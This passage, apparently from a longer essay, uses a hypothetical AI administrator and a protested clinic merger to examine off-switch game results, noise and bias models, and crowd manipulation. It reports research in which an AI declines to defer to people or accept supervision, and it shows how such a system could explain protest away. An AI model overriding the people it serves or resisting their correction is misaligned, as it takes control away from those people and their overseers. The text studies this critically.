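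One reply is that an AI should not defer to people who are probably wrong, and Neth notes that Milli and colleagues made a similar point in 2017. Neth accepts that Rob is acting rationally by its own standards. But whether Rob should ask then depends on its starting beliefs about Alice, and the off-switch game was supposed to make the machine safe without anyone having to get those beliefs right.

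*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) changes the off-switch game so that the machine first has to learn the person's utility. The person sends it a set of choices, some of them mistaken, and the machine infers a range of possible utilities before deciding whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. When the person makes mistakes, the machine defers only if it is uncertain about her utility, and even then it may not, depending on the numbers.

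They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility, as a standard neural network would, never waited for the person. When consulting the person has a cost, a machine without uncertainty never waits, even if the person is perfectly rational. Public consultations always cost something, so an administrator that discards its uncertainty has no reason to hold one.

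Some apparent noise comes from questions that force people to choose between options they cannot rank. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that people in this position will look irrational to the machine. A resident may have no settled view on whether keeping a familiar doctor is worth more than a shorter wait for surgery. If a survey makes her pick one, she may pick differently next month. An AI that fits a Boltzmann model to her answers will raise its estimate of the noise in her choices. It will then give less weight to her objection to the merger, even if she has no doubt about that objection.

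An AI may have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person when each knows something the other doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has code for deleting a person's files. The assistant can see whether the code is the old or the new type, but only the person knows which operating system she has. New code on the old system crashes her computer, while old code on the new system merely fails. Always asking her is worth 1 on average, but running old code without asking, and asking only about new code, is worth 1.75. Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that observes everything the person observes never needs to defer to her. An administrator with access to every database in the district might easily believe that it observes everything residents do, and overlook something they know, such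 as the bus timetable.

With two AI systems, the effect can reverse. In some of the games in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), an AI becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human supervisor becomes less rational.

Neth distinguishes deferring to people from learning from them, and a weaker result about learning still holds despite the argument about misleading signals. Rob can never expect to lose by hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for itself, as long as it maximizes expected utility and trusts its own updating. In the district, with one resident at a beta of 0.5, obeying her is worth 0.78 and ignoring her is worth 0.8. Listening to her and then deciding is also worth 0.8, because nothing she says would change the decision. Listening becomes valuable when there are more residents.

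### A thousand unreliable residents

Suppose that every resident states a view on the merger and that their errors are independent. Each objection multiplies the odds of harm by exp(1/beta), and each approval divides them by the same amount. Only the margin counts:

likelihood ratio = exp(net margin of objections / beta)

At a beta of 5, each resident is right only 55% of the time. A net margin of 10 objections gives a ratio of 7.4, which is not enough to justify restoring the clinics. A net margin of 11 gives 9.03, just above break-even, so the administrator should restore them. In a district of 1,001 adults, a margin of 11 means 506 objections against 495 approvals.

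The argument goes back to the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who wrote in 1785 about large numbers of people independently judging two alternatives. *Aggregating Information by Voting* ranks it among the strongest cases ever made for democracy. Each of these residents is only slightly more reliable than a coin flip. But if the merger harmed them, objections would outnumber approvals by about 100 on average, and in more than 99% of cases by at least 11. If the administrator polled all of them and followed the evidence, it could expect almost exactly 0.9, as much as it would get from one perfectly reliable objector.

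The required margin grows only in proportion to the noise. At a beta of 50, each resident is right 50.5% of the time, and a margin of 110 is enough. To dismiss a margin of 300, the administrator would have to assume a beta above 136, which means each resident is right about 50.2% of the time or less. Hardly anyone believes that people are so bad at judging whether losing a clinic has hurt them. An AI that dismisses a large majority must therefore be assuming something else, usually that many residents made the same error for the same reason, so their objections are not independent.

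The arithmetic also assumes that residents simply report what they think. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, studies citizens who decide strategically whether to protest when the policy maker's interests differ from theirs. If each citizen's information is too imprecise, protest cannot convey it, however many informed citizens there are and even if the conflict of interest is small. The administrator is supposed to have no conflict with the residents, but the residents may not believe that. In experiments by Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, sharing information within groups changed who protested and led to better policy choices when the conflict was high. Sharing information also makes people's errors less independent, so each additional protester adds less evidence.

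### What staying home means

In a real protest, most people say nothing. Suppose that 100 of the district's 1,000 residents march and 900 stay home. The administrator has to decide how to interpret the silence of the 900, and its interpretation can matter far more than beta. The table is still based on independent errors and a 10% probability of harm before the protest.

| What the AI assumes about residents who stay home | Probability of harm after 100 of 1,000 march |
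|---|---|
| They approve of the merger (beta = 5) | Practically zero |
| Their silence is no evidence either way (beta = 5) | Practically certain |
| Most stay home regardless: 12% march after a harmful merger, 6% after a good one | Above 99.9% |
| Many march regardless: 30% march after a harmful merger, 15% after a good one | Practically zero |

If silence means approval, a march by 100 of 1,000 residents counts as a net margin of 800 in favor of the merger. In each of the bottom two rows, the AI expects twice as many marchers after a harmful merger as after a good one, so each marcher carries the same weight as evidence. The rows differ only in the turnout the AI expects. If it expects 120 marchers after a harmful merger and 60 after a good one, a crowd of 100 suggests harm. If it expects 300 and 150, the same crowd suggests that the merger was good. An administrator that overestimates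 how readily people protest will therefore mistake an ordinary protest for a sign of contentment.

People stay home for many reasons other than approval. *Aggregating Information by Voting* finds that less-informed people may prefer to abstain and leave the decision to better-informed neighbors. Others lack the time. In *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024) model a policy maker who sees only the total turnout, which includes activists who would come regardless. Citizens who find protesting too burdensome never come, and those who enjoy it always do. The rest decide based on what they know about the policy, so only their choices carry information about it.

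In this model, costs can make a protest more credible, because someone who gives up a day's pay to march probably has a reason. So if marching was expensive, an administrator that treats a crowd as noise because it is small may be dismissing strong evidence.

Treating protest as noise can also make it less informative. Ekmekci and Lauermann find that when activists far outnumber informed citizens, the policy maker is unlikely to react to turnout, so informed citizens have less reason to come, which makes turnout even less informative. A small change in participation costs can keep them away altogether. The same thing happens if the policy maker demands too much evidence before changing course. Residents who learn that the administrator has set a high beta, or that it is 99% sure of the merger, may sensibly stay home, and later turnouts will then seem to confirm that protest is noise.

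Fear has a similar effect. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models people who want to express dissent but may be punished if they exceed what an authority tolerates. Compliant people want to say no more than is permitted, self-censoring people hold back, and defiant people speak their minds and accept the risk. If every offense carries the same penalty, only bold people with strong grievances defy the authority, while moderate critics retreat to the permitted level. If the penalty grows with the offense and surveillance is imperfect, mild critics say what they think, while people with the strongest grievances understate them. An AI that took the strength of a complaint at face value would then underestimate the most serious harm.

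Daymude and colleagues prove that an authority can completely silence any population by tolerating no dissent, observing everything, and threatening a punishment severe enough to deter even the boldest person. Everyone stays silent, so the authority never has to punish anyone. Silence is equally certain whether people are content or desperate, so its likelihood ratio is exactly one. An administrator that read this silence as approval at a beta of 5 would count 1,000 votes for the merger and multiply the odds in the merger's favor by exp(200), a number with 87 digits.

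An authority can build such a regime without intending to. In simulations, it starts with a moderate policy, makes small random changes, and keeps those that reduce the combined cost of dissent and punishment. In one run with 100,000 people, it first moved to tolerating all dissent, because punishing so many people was too costly. It then lowered its tolerance step by step while increasing surveillance and penalties, until there was almost no dissent. When people were bold enough and their desire to dissent was moderate, the authority almost never ended up suppressing dissent.

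The evidence for the model is limited. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows*, the researchers have no data to test it, since nobody can observe what people would have said without an authority. They point instead to cases that fit, such as the fall in visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics after the 2013 revelations about US National Security Agency surveillance. An AI administrator would presumably not be designed to minimize dissent, but if it judged its policies by the number of complaints and counted silence as approval, it would count any change that made complaining harder as an improvement in people's lives.

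## Protest treated as a systematic bias

Loss aversion fits the clinic protest better than the other shared errors that could lead an AI administrator to dismiss a large majority. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that people typically weigh a loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain of the same size. If residents do this, an AI can predict a protest against a merger that it considers good for them, and disregard the protest when it comes.

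### Loss aversion and the merger

Suppose the merger gives every household a gain of 1.5, from better surgeons and shorter waits, and a loss of 1, from longer journeys and the departure of a familiar doctor. To residents who weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the merger feels like

1.5 − 2.25 × 1 = −0.75

so they protest. Even if the AI knows all three numbers, it still has to decide what the 2.25 means. If the extra weight is an error, the residents' real preferences weigh gains and losses equally, the merger is worth 1.5 − 1 = +0.5, and it should stay. If the extra weight is part of what they value, the merger is worth −0.75 and should go. The residents behave identically in both cases, which makes this an everyday instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem.

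An AI would rarely know the gain in advance. Suppose it knows the loss is 1 and thinks the gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. The merger then looks worth +1 on average, with a 25% chance of harm. All households protest if the gain is below 2.25, and none do if it is higher. An AI that counts the extra weight as part of what residents value will conclude from a protest that the merger is certainly bad. If it instead treats the weight as an error, it learns only that the gain is between 0 and 2.25. The probability of harm rises to 44%, but the AI keeps the merger because the average gain is still 1.125, which makes the merger look worth +0.125.

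The second AI assigns the protest a likelihood ratio of 2.4 whether ten households march or ten thousand. A margin of 11 objections was decisive when errors were independent, but this AI assumes that every household has the same bias, so once one has objected, further objections add no evidence.

The decision also depends on the size of the bias. In this example, the AI keeps the merger if it assumes losses weigh more than twice as much as gains, and restores the clinics if it assumes they weigh less than twice as much. Few people would trust an estimate of 2.25 to settle this, especially one that comes from choices about something other than clinics.

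Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a 1990 experiment in which students priced a coffee mug. Students who had just been given the mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and cash valued it at $3.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, so the difference seems irrational. But Infante and colleagues point out that this does not establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

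The administrator could try to settle the matter by measuring how much the loss hurts. If residents expect to miss their old doctor for years but stop thinking about her within a month, they have made a forecasting error. If they miss her as much as they expected, the extra weight they gave the loss was accurate. This is hard to measure because people's reports of their own happiness depend on what they are thinking about at the time. A survey about the clinic closures would draw attention to them and probably make them seem more important than they are on an ordinary day.

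### Short-sightedness and status quo bias

Other biases create the same difficulty. The values in the table are the same gain of 1.5 and loss of 1. For short-sightedness, the added assumption is that the loss comes at once and the gain later.

| Bias | How the merger feels to residents | Worth if the bias is an error | Worth if it is part of what they value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion (losses count 2.25 times) | 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75 | +0.5 | −0.75 |
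| Short-sightedness (later gains count half) | 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Status quo bias (any change has to overcome a penalty of 0.75) | 1.5 − 1 − 0.75 = −0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |

Governments already overrule some short-sightedness, for instance by making people save for retirement. But a resident of 85 has good reason to care more about this year than about the hospital's tenth year. Another resident may doubt the promise. If she thinks the later gain has a 50% chance of arriving, she calculates 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25, the same result as for someone who cares half as much about the future. An AI that trusts its own forecasts is likely to mistake her distrust for short-sightedness.

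The AI has to treat a preference for the status quo consistently over time, however it interprets that preference. After a few years the hospital will be the familiar option, and the same bias will favor keeping it. If the merger left residents 0.5 worse off, reversing it would be worth +0.5 to them, but with a penalty of 0.75 for any change, they would oppose the reversal. An administrator that dismisses the first protest as status quo bias therefore can't count the later calm as approval.

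### When the AI assumes the wrong bias

Between 2021 and 2024, several machine-learning papers examined what happens when an AI has the wrong model of human error. Studying real people is of limited use here, because nobody knows their true preferences independently of their behavior. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people and chose their preferences. They started with the Bellman equation, which values an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows. They changed one part of the equation at a time to produce eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism, random error and a form of loss aversion. The simulated people acted in 20 small random worlds, and an AI tried to infer from up to 30 of their steps which of 64 possible reward functions they had.

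When the AI knew a person's exact bias, seven of the eight kinds of bias could, at some settings, make the person's behavior reveal more about their preferences than perfectly rational behavior did. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much she cared about speed, so her behavior revealed almost nothing about this preference (0.004 on a scale where full knowledge is about 1.39). A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged in the same way if she cared little about speed, but drove off the road to overtake if she cared a lot, so her behavior scored 0.70.

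Random errors can be informative too. If residents make more mistakes when less is at stake, the share who object to a merger is a clue to how harmful it is. If they all objected to any merger that was even slightly harmful, a unanimous protest would not reveal how harmful it was. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases noisily rational choices completely identify a person's reward function, while perfectly rational choices reveal nothing about it.

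Loss aversion, the bias that an administrator would most naturally cite against the protesters, was the exception. The study found no setting in which it made people more informative than rational people, even to an AI that modeled it correctly. It has the same drawback in the clinic example, where loss-averse households protest against many good mergers as well as bad ones.

The AI did far worse when it assumed noisy rationality but the person had some other bias. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for her to consider. An AI that assumes noisy rationality concludes that she thinks the nearby reward is about as good. Chan and colleagues found that such inferences could be worse than ignoring the behavior and keeping the AI's initial beliefs. The AI often did much better if it assumed the right kind of bias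 but the wrong strength. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another was also less harmful than assuming noisy rationality.

Ignoring any protest that it cannot model well would help an AI administrator only if its starting beliefs were sound. The AI's 90% confidence in the merger came from interpreting earlier behavior with the same error model. If that model is wrong about the protest, it was probably also wrong about the clinic visits and complaints that made the merger look good.

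### How accurate the error model has to be

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong conclusions or to disastrous ones. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that both can happen.

Hong and colleagues' negative result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any error model and any set of observations, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose preferences the AI gets badly wrong, with more than half the largest possible squared error. This person deviates from the model at precisely the actions the AI observed, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

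Their positive result is a bound on the error:

average squared error in the inferred preferences ≤ (2 / c) × average gap between actual and assumed behavior

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and *c* is a positive constant that depends on how people choose. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which means roughly that if an action becomes less attractive as a preference gets stronger, it must not become more attractive again as the preference gets stronger still. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because she now likes chocolate even more.

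The bound agreed with simulations of people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events, or were still learning a task. Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An AI that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land, and its estimate improved steadily as its model came closer to how they played.

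A proportionate error would be tolerable in the clinic example. If losses really weigh 1.9 times as much as gains and the AI assumes 2.1, it will keep a merger that it should have reversed, but the expected cost is only 0.05 per household. (This counts the extra weight as an error. If it is part of what residents value, the cost is far larger, because the AI has misjudged more than its size.)

But protest may not satisfy the condition. At first, fewer residents stay home as a merger becomes more harmful. If it becomes so harmful that people are too ill, poor or frightened to march, more of them stay home again, and the condition rules out this pattern. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails risks "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

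Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, worked out exactly which errors a model can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the AI has unlimited observations, and ask whether the reward function it infers will be equivalent to the true one. The answer depends on how much the AI needs to get right:

| What the AI assumes | Errors it tolerates if it must rank every course of action correctly | Errors it tolerates if it only has to identify the best ones |
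|---|---|---|
| People always choose optimally | None | None |
| People are noisily rational (Boltzmann) | Only a wrong noise level | Any, as long as people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often |

A wrong noise level matters less here than it did for a single protest, because with unlimited data an AI can learn which options people prefer even if it misjudges how noisy their choices are. This does not hold for loss aversion, which is systematic. If loss aversion is an error, the residents most often choose the option that is worse for them, and an AI that expects only random mistakes will conclude that they want the old clinics. It will then restore the clinics although the merger was better for the residents, which is the reverse of explaining protest away.

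*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) then examines how large the errors could be. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank every course of action the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the AI is even slightly wrong about how people discount the future or about what their actions lead to, the distance between the reward function it infers and the true one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

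Suppose residents value next year at 90% of this year, and the AI assumes 91%. Take any account of what they want from the merger, and make a second account by adding 90 to this year's value and subtracting 100 from next year's. For the residents, the changes cancel out, because 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0, so they behave identically under both accounts. But the AI calculates 90 − 0.91 × 100 = −1, so a merger it values at +0.5 under the first account is worth −0.5 under the second.

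The second account is absurd, since no resident values the first year that much and dreads the second. But the theorem covers the worst case, so one absurd account is enough to void the guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that the problem might shrink if the AI could rule out such accounts in advance.

They also criticize the more hopeful result of Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined. Another objection is that, by the measure of error Hong and colleagues use, two reward functions can be very close and still rank everything in opposite orders. For example, one resident may like the merger very slightly and another dislike it very slightly. The order determines whether an administrator should keep the merger or reverse it, which favors the stricter measure.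 But when preferences are that weak, choosing wrongly does little harm. Errors that reverse a strong preference are the most worrying, and misreading loss aversion can cause them.

Later work has not removed the problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an AI that learns from someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or whose choices are either more random or less random than the AI assumes. The resulting error remains however many demonstrations the AI sees, so watching a protest for longer would not help an administrator with this problem. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* notes that earlier models of irrationality did not let bias depend on context. This matters in the district, where residents may be loss-averse about their doctor but indifferent to losing a bus stop.

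One response is to train the AI on cases where the preferences are already known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes. This may be feasible for a robot arm whose target the programmers chose. A district has few such cases, because someone would first have to establish what residents really wanted in past disputes.

### What economists do with inconsistent choices

Economists have argued about the same question since psychologists convinced them that people's choices are often inconsistent. If people choose one thing in the morning and another in the evening, a government that wants to respect their choices has to know which choice to respect.

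Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to rank options without any theory of what people really want. They separate the options from ancillary conditions, features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner considers irrelevant to its merits. Examples are the order of the options, the time of the decision, and which option is labeled "status quo". By their criterion, one option is better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. They prove that this criterion never ranks options in a circle, and that every other criterion that never overrules people's choices ranks fewer pairs of options.

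If residents would choose the clinics regardless of which arrangement is already in place, the criterion clearly favors the clinics, and the AI should restore them. But if residents would keep whichever arrangement they had, neither the merger nor the clinics is better, and neither the AI nor the residents could claim otherwise.

The criterion also doesn't determine which choice to trust if residents voted for the merger a year in advance and then marched when the doors closed. Some people would trust the earlier choice because residents made it calmly, while others would trust the later one because residents had by then experienced the merger's effects. Bernheim and Rangel discuss the same kind of reversal and conclude that patterns of choice alone cannot settle the question.

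Bernheim and Rangel also propose deciding what counts as an ancillary condition by asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A car's color does not depend on who picks it, so color belongs to the car. The same test helps with loss aversion. Missing a familiar doctor is just as painful whether residents or an AI closed the clinic, so that pain belongs to the outcome and should count in full. But if residents oppose "closing four clinics" and support "opening one hospital" when both phrases describe the same merger, the wording is an ancillary condition. An administrator could check for this by wording its consultation both ways. Bernheim and Rangel accept that different analysts will classify conditions differently.

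To settle more cases, they let a planner exclude some choices, such as those people made while confused or manipulated, and they want explicit reasons for each exclusion. An administrator could easily abuse this power. If it excluded every choice residents made while the clinics were the status quo, the protest would no longer count, and the remaining evidence might well favor the merger.

Many behavioral economists go further and try to recover the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned soundly, an approach that Infante and colleagues call preference purification. The closest parallel to the administrator is a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker published in 2001. They imagine a physician choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. The physician estimates from those answers how loss-averse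 the patient is and how far she misjudges probabilities, replaces both with neutral values, and chooses the treatment that the corrected preferences favor. In the district, the same correction replaces the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 with 1 and turns −0.75 into +0.5. Unlike the unconscious patient, the residents can object to the correction, but an AI that corrects for loss aversion will apply the same correction to their objection.

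Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes each person's psychology contains a perfectly rational agent, whose preferences would emerge if the distortions were removed. They see no psychological account of such an agent and no reason to think its preferences would be consistent. In their example, a man named Joe is more likely to take cream cake when the cafeteria displays it prominently. If Joe gained unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control but otherwise stayed the same, he might still want the cake more when it is in front of him, because wanting it is not an error of reasoning.

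They accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying one energy company more for the same product that another sells for less. A resident who protests because she wrongly believes that the hospital charges fees is also mistaken, and the AI can correct her by showing her the price list. If she keeps protesting, that belief was not the reason. She may value a familiar doctor, and a price list can't show how much that is worth to her.

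The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purification on different grounds. As Infante and colleagues describe his view, satisfying people's preferences is not the same as making their lives go well, but their preferences are usually good evidence of what would do so. Flaws such as status quo bias and myopia weaken that evidence, so an analyst has reason to set the affected preferences aside. *On the Econ within* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to Hausman, acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach it criticizes.

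Hausman's argument can justify giving a biased protest less weight, but it is not new evidence for the merger. The AI's earlier estimate may also rest on choices with the same flaws, since residents who are short-sighted enough to protest for the wrong reasons were presumably just as short-sighted when they used the old clinics.

A later defense, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that purification does not need an inner rational agent. It relies on structural rationality, which philosophers usually understand as consistency among a person's attitudes, instead of on flawless reasoning. This answers the charge that purification depends on implausible psychology. But the AI cannot work out from consistency alone which way to correct people. The students with the mugs would be equally consistent if they all valued a mug at $3.12 or all valued it at $7.12.

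*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles economists use to infer what is good for people from their choices. The first is that what is good for a person does not depend on the context in which she chooses. The second, consumer sovereignty, is that she is the judge of what is good for her. These principles conflict when residents prefer whichever arrangement they already have. An administrator that discounts their protest as status quo bias has chosen the first principle over the second, even if its designers thought they were only estimating a parameter.

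## Protest treated as manipulation

A campaign can mislead a whole district as thoroughly as a bias can. Suppose the landlord of the old clinic buildings would lose his rent in the merger, and the AI administrator suspects he is behind the protest against it. Unlike loss aversion, which is a lasting feature of people, a campaign may or may not have happened, so the AI has to give it a probability. That probability can limit how much a protest can prove, whatever its size.

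### Why numbers do not cancel a shared error

A thousand residents who were each right only 55% of the time were together almost as reliable as one objector who was always right. This was only because their errors were independent and so largely canceled out, which errors with a common cause don't do.

People can make the same error without having met. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government in late 2007 asking a panel of economists whether a recession is coming. The government stops them from talking to one another, but they have all read the same reassuring bank figures and learned the same theories, so when one is wrong, the others tend to be wrong too. If each economist is more likely to be right than wrong on 80% of such questions, and more likely to be wrong on the other 20%, the majority's accuracy approaches 80% as the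 panel grows but never exceeds it.

A large crowd can even do worse than one of its members. In another of their examples, each person answers the easy half of the questions correctly 99% of the time and the hard half 49% of the time, so one person is right on 74% of all questions. The majority vote of a very large crowd is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones, so it is right only about half the time.

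*Odds Law* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for how much a common cause reduces a crowd's effective size. If the correlation between any two people's votes is γ, the crowd's vote share is never more stable than that of 1/γ independent people. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand residents count for about ten. With a noise level (beta) of 5, it takes eleven independent people to change the administrator's mind, so ten are not enough even if they all object.

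### A ceiling on what a crowd can prove

Let *m* be the probability that a campaign would produce a mass protest whether or not the merger is bad. Without such a campaign, a mass protest follows a harmful merger with probability *h* and a good one with probability *g*. The likelihood ratio is then:

likelihood ratio = [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *h*] / [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *g*]

A larger crowd is less likely to have gathered by chance over a good merger, so *g* shrinks as the crowd grows. In the best case for the protesters, *h* is 1 and *g* is 0. The top of the fraction is then 1 and the bottom is *m*, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/*m*, however many people march. As before, the table starts from a 10% probability that the merger has harmed the residents.

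| Probability of a campaign (*m*) | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest possible probability of harm | What the AI does at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 92% | Restores the clinics |
| 5% | 20 | 69% | Restores the clinics |
| 11% (1/9) | 9 | 50% | Either, since the two are worth the same |
| 20% | 5 | 36% | Keeps the merger |
| 50% | 2 | 18% | Keeps the merger |

With independent errors and a beta of 5, a net margin of 100 objections had a likelihood ratio of nearly 500 million. A 20% suspicion of a campaign reduces that to less than 5. Residents would gain little by collecting more signatures, because only evidence about the campaign itself could now make much difference.

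Dietrich and List (2004) prove something similar for courts in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. As a jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Depending on how much doubt counts as reasonable, a jury of any size may be unable to establish guilt.

The ceiling rests on assumptions that an administrator could easily get wrong. *m* is how often a campaign would cause a mass protest after a *good* merger. The most tempting mistake is to confuse it with the probability that somebody organized the protest, which is close to 100% for any large march because someone has to choose the date and hire the loudspeakers. *m* should be lower, because organizers often fail when nobody has a grievance. An AI that saw organizers behind 90% of marches and set *m* at 90% would have a ceiling of 1.1, and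 no protest could then raise its estimate of the probability of harm above 11%.

The formula also assumes that the AI learns only that the protest was large, and that a campaign could produce a crowd of any size. If the landlord could afford at most 300 marchers, his campaign could not fully explain a march of 600, and the ceiling would not apply to it.

Finally, the formula assumes that the campaign sways as many people as it needs to. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, describes a weaker kind of influence, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise uses their own judgment. When the leader is wrong, a large majority is still right as long as the voters who think for themselves outweigh the copiers:

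share who copy the leader < gap / (1 + gap)

The gap is how much more often people choose the right option than the wrong one when they judge for themselves. At a beta of 5, the gap is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so a large crowd remains reliable if fewer than about 9% of its members copy the landlord. At a beta of 0.5, the limit is 43%. An AI should estimate how many people the landlord could sway before it discounts everyone else's judgment because of his involvement.

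*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) describes a political leader who does roughly this. Some citizens protest regardless of what they know about the policy, to manipulate the leader. The leader discounts the turnout to allow for them and changes the policy if enough moderates seem to remain. If the administrator thought 100 of 600 marchers were the landlord's people, it would still have to explain the other 500.

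### When a bigger protest counts for less

Unlike in the examples so far, a larger protest can be less persuasive than a smaller one if the AI becomes more suspicious as the crowd grows. Suppose the AI thinks that residents seldom march in large numbers on their own, while paid organizers usually bring out big crowds. Before anyone marches, it puts the probability of a paid campaign at 20%, whether the merger is good or bad. The middle columns show the probability it assigns to each turnout, out of 1,000 residents. The remaining probability is that nobody marches.

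| Marchers | Harmful merger, no campaign | Good merger, no campaign | Campaign | Probability of a campaign after the march | Probability of harm after the march |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 200 | 50% | 2% | 10% | 27% | 56% |
| 600 | 2% | 0% | 90% | 99% | 11% |

The AI restores the clinics if 200 people march, but not if 600 do. With 600 marchers, it becomes almost certain that there was a campaign, so its estimate of the probability of harm stays close to the original 10%.

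The AI has applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout, and this kind of reasoning is sometimes sound. If 1,500 signatures arrived from a district with 1,000 residents, the surplus would be good reason to trust the petition less. The AI's mistake here is to assume that 600 residents would hardly ever march of their own accord, even if the merger had done them serious harm.

Experience may not correct that assumption, because the AI uses it to interpret the experience. Suppose the AI holds its 20% estimate about as firmly as if it had seen one campaign in five disputes. It then encounters ten mass protests and records each as a campaign. After the first, its estimate rises to two in six, or 33%. After the tenth, it is 11 in 15, or 73%, and the ceiling on the likelihood ratio has fallen from 5 to about 1.4. The next protest could raise the probability of harm to 13% at most, even if all ten earlier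 protests had been about real harm.

An error model like this is self-sealing because the AI treats objections that might have exposed the model as wrong as evidence for it. Evidence from outside the model, such as the coach company's invoices, could still show that it is wrong. But if the AI took missing invoices as a sign of a well-hidden campaign, their absence could not correct the model either.

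### Eighteen million fake comments

An administrator could avoid the ceiling by setting *m* to zero, but then anyone able to fake a crowd could dictate its policies. People have faked crowds in public consultations. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster speeds. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reports in *New York Attorney General*.

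A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The group hired companies to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but the companies made up the comments and signed them with real people's names without asking, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). One company used personal details stolen in a data breach. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three of the hired companies agreed to pay $4.4 million.

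There were also fake comments in favor of net neutrality. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million under false names, and another 1.6 million came from a source that investigators never identified. The total, 9.3 million, was slightly more than the industry's. An AI that simply counted comments would mostly have measured the amount of fraud on each side.

An AI that threw out the whole collection would have lost many real opinions. Singel (2018), in *Filtering Out the Bots*, used an analysis by the data scientist Jeff Kao, who had separated about 800,000 individually worded comments from the form letters and fraud. Of the individually worded comments, 99.7% opposed the repeal. Singel matched 646,041 of them to congressional districts and found strong support for net neutrality in both Democratic and Republican districts.

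People who write their own comments usually care more than most, so that figure does not mean that 99.7% of Americans opposed the repeal. The filter also removed comments from honest people who had signed a form letter. If the Attorney General's count is right, about 4 million comments were not fake, several times as many as the filter kept. Still, someone who examined the comments individually could recover much of the evidence despite the fraud.

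The same filter would be less useful today, because a language model can word every fake comment differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that manipulative AI-generated content could erode public trust in information systems. An administrator who shared this distrust would raise *m* for every petition and consultation, and honest objectors would lose influence because of other people's fraud. Preventing fraud has the opposite effect. The Attorney General recommended technical barriers to automated mass submissions. If these cut *m* from 20% to 5%, the ceiling for honest objectors would rise from 5 to 20.

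The right value of *m* also depends on the form of the protest. An online comment can cost 50 cents to buy, but paying someone to travel to a march and stay all afternoon would cost far more. An administrator that learned how suspicious to be from online comments and applied the same suspicion to marches would badly underestimate how many marchers were sincere.

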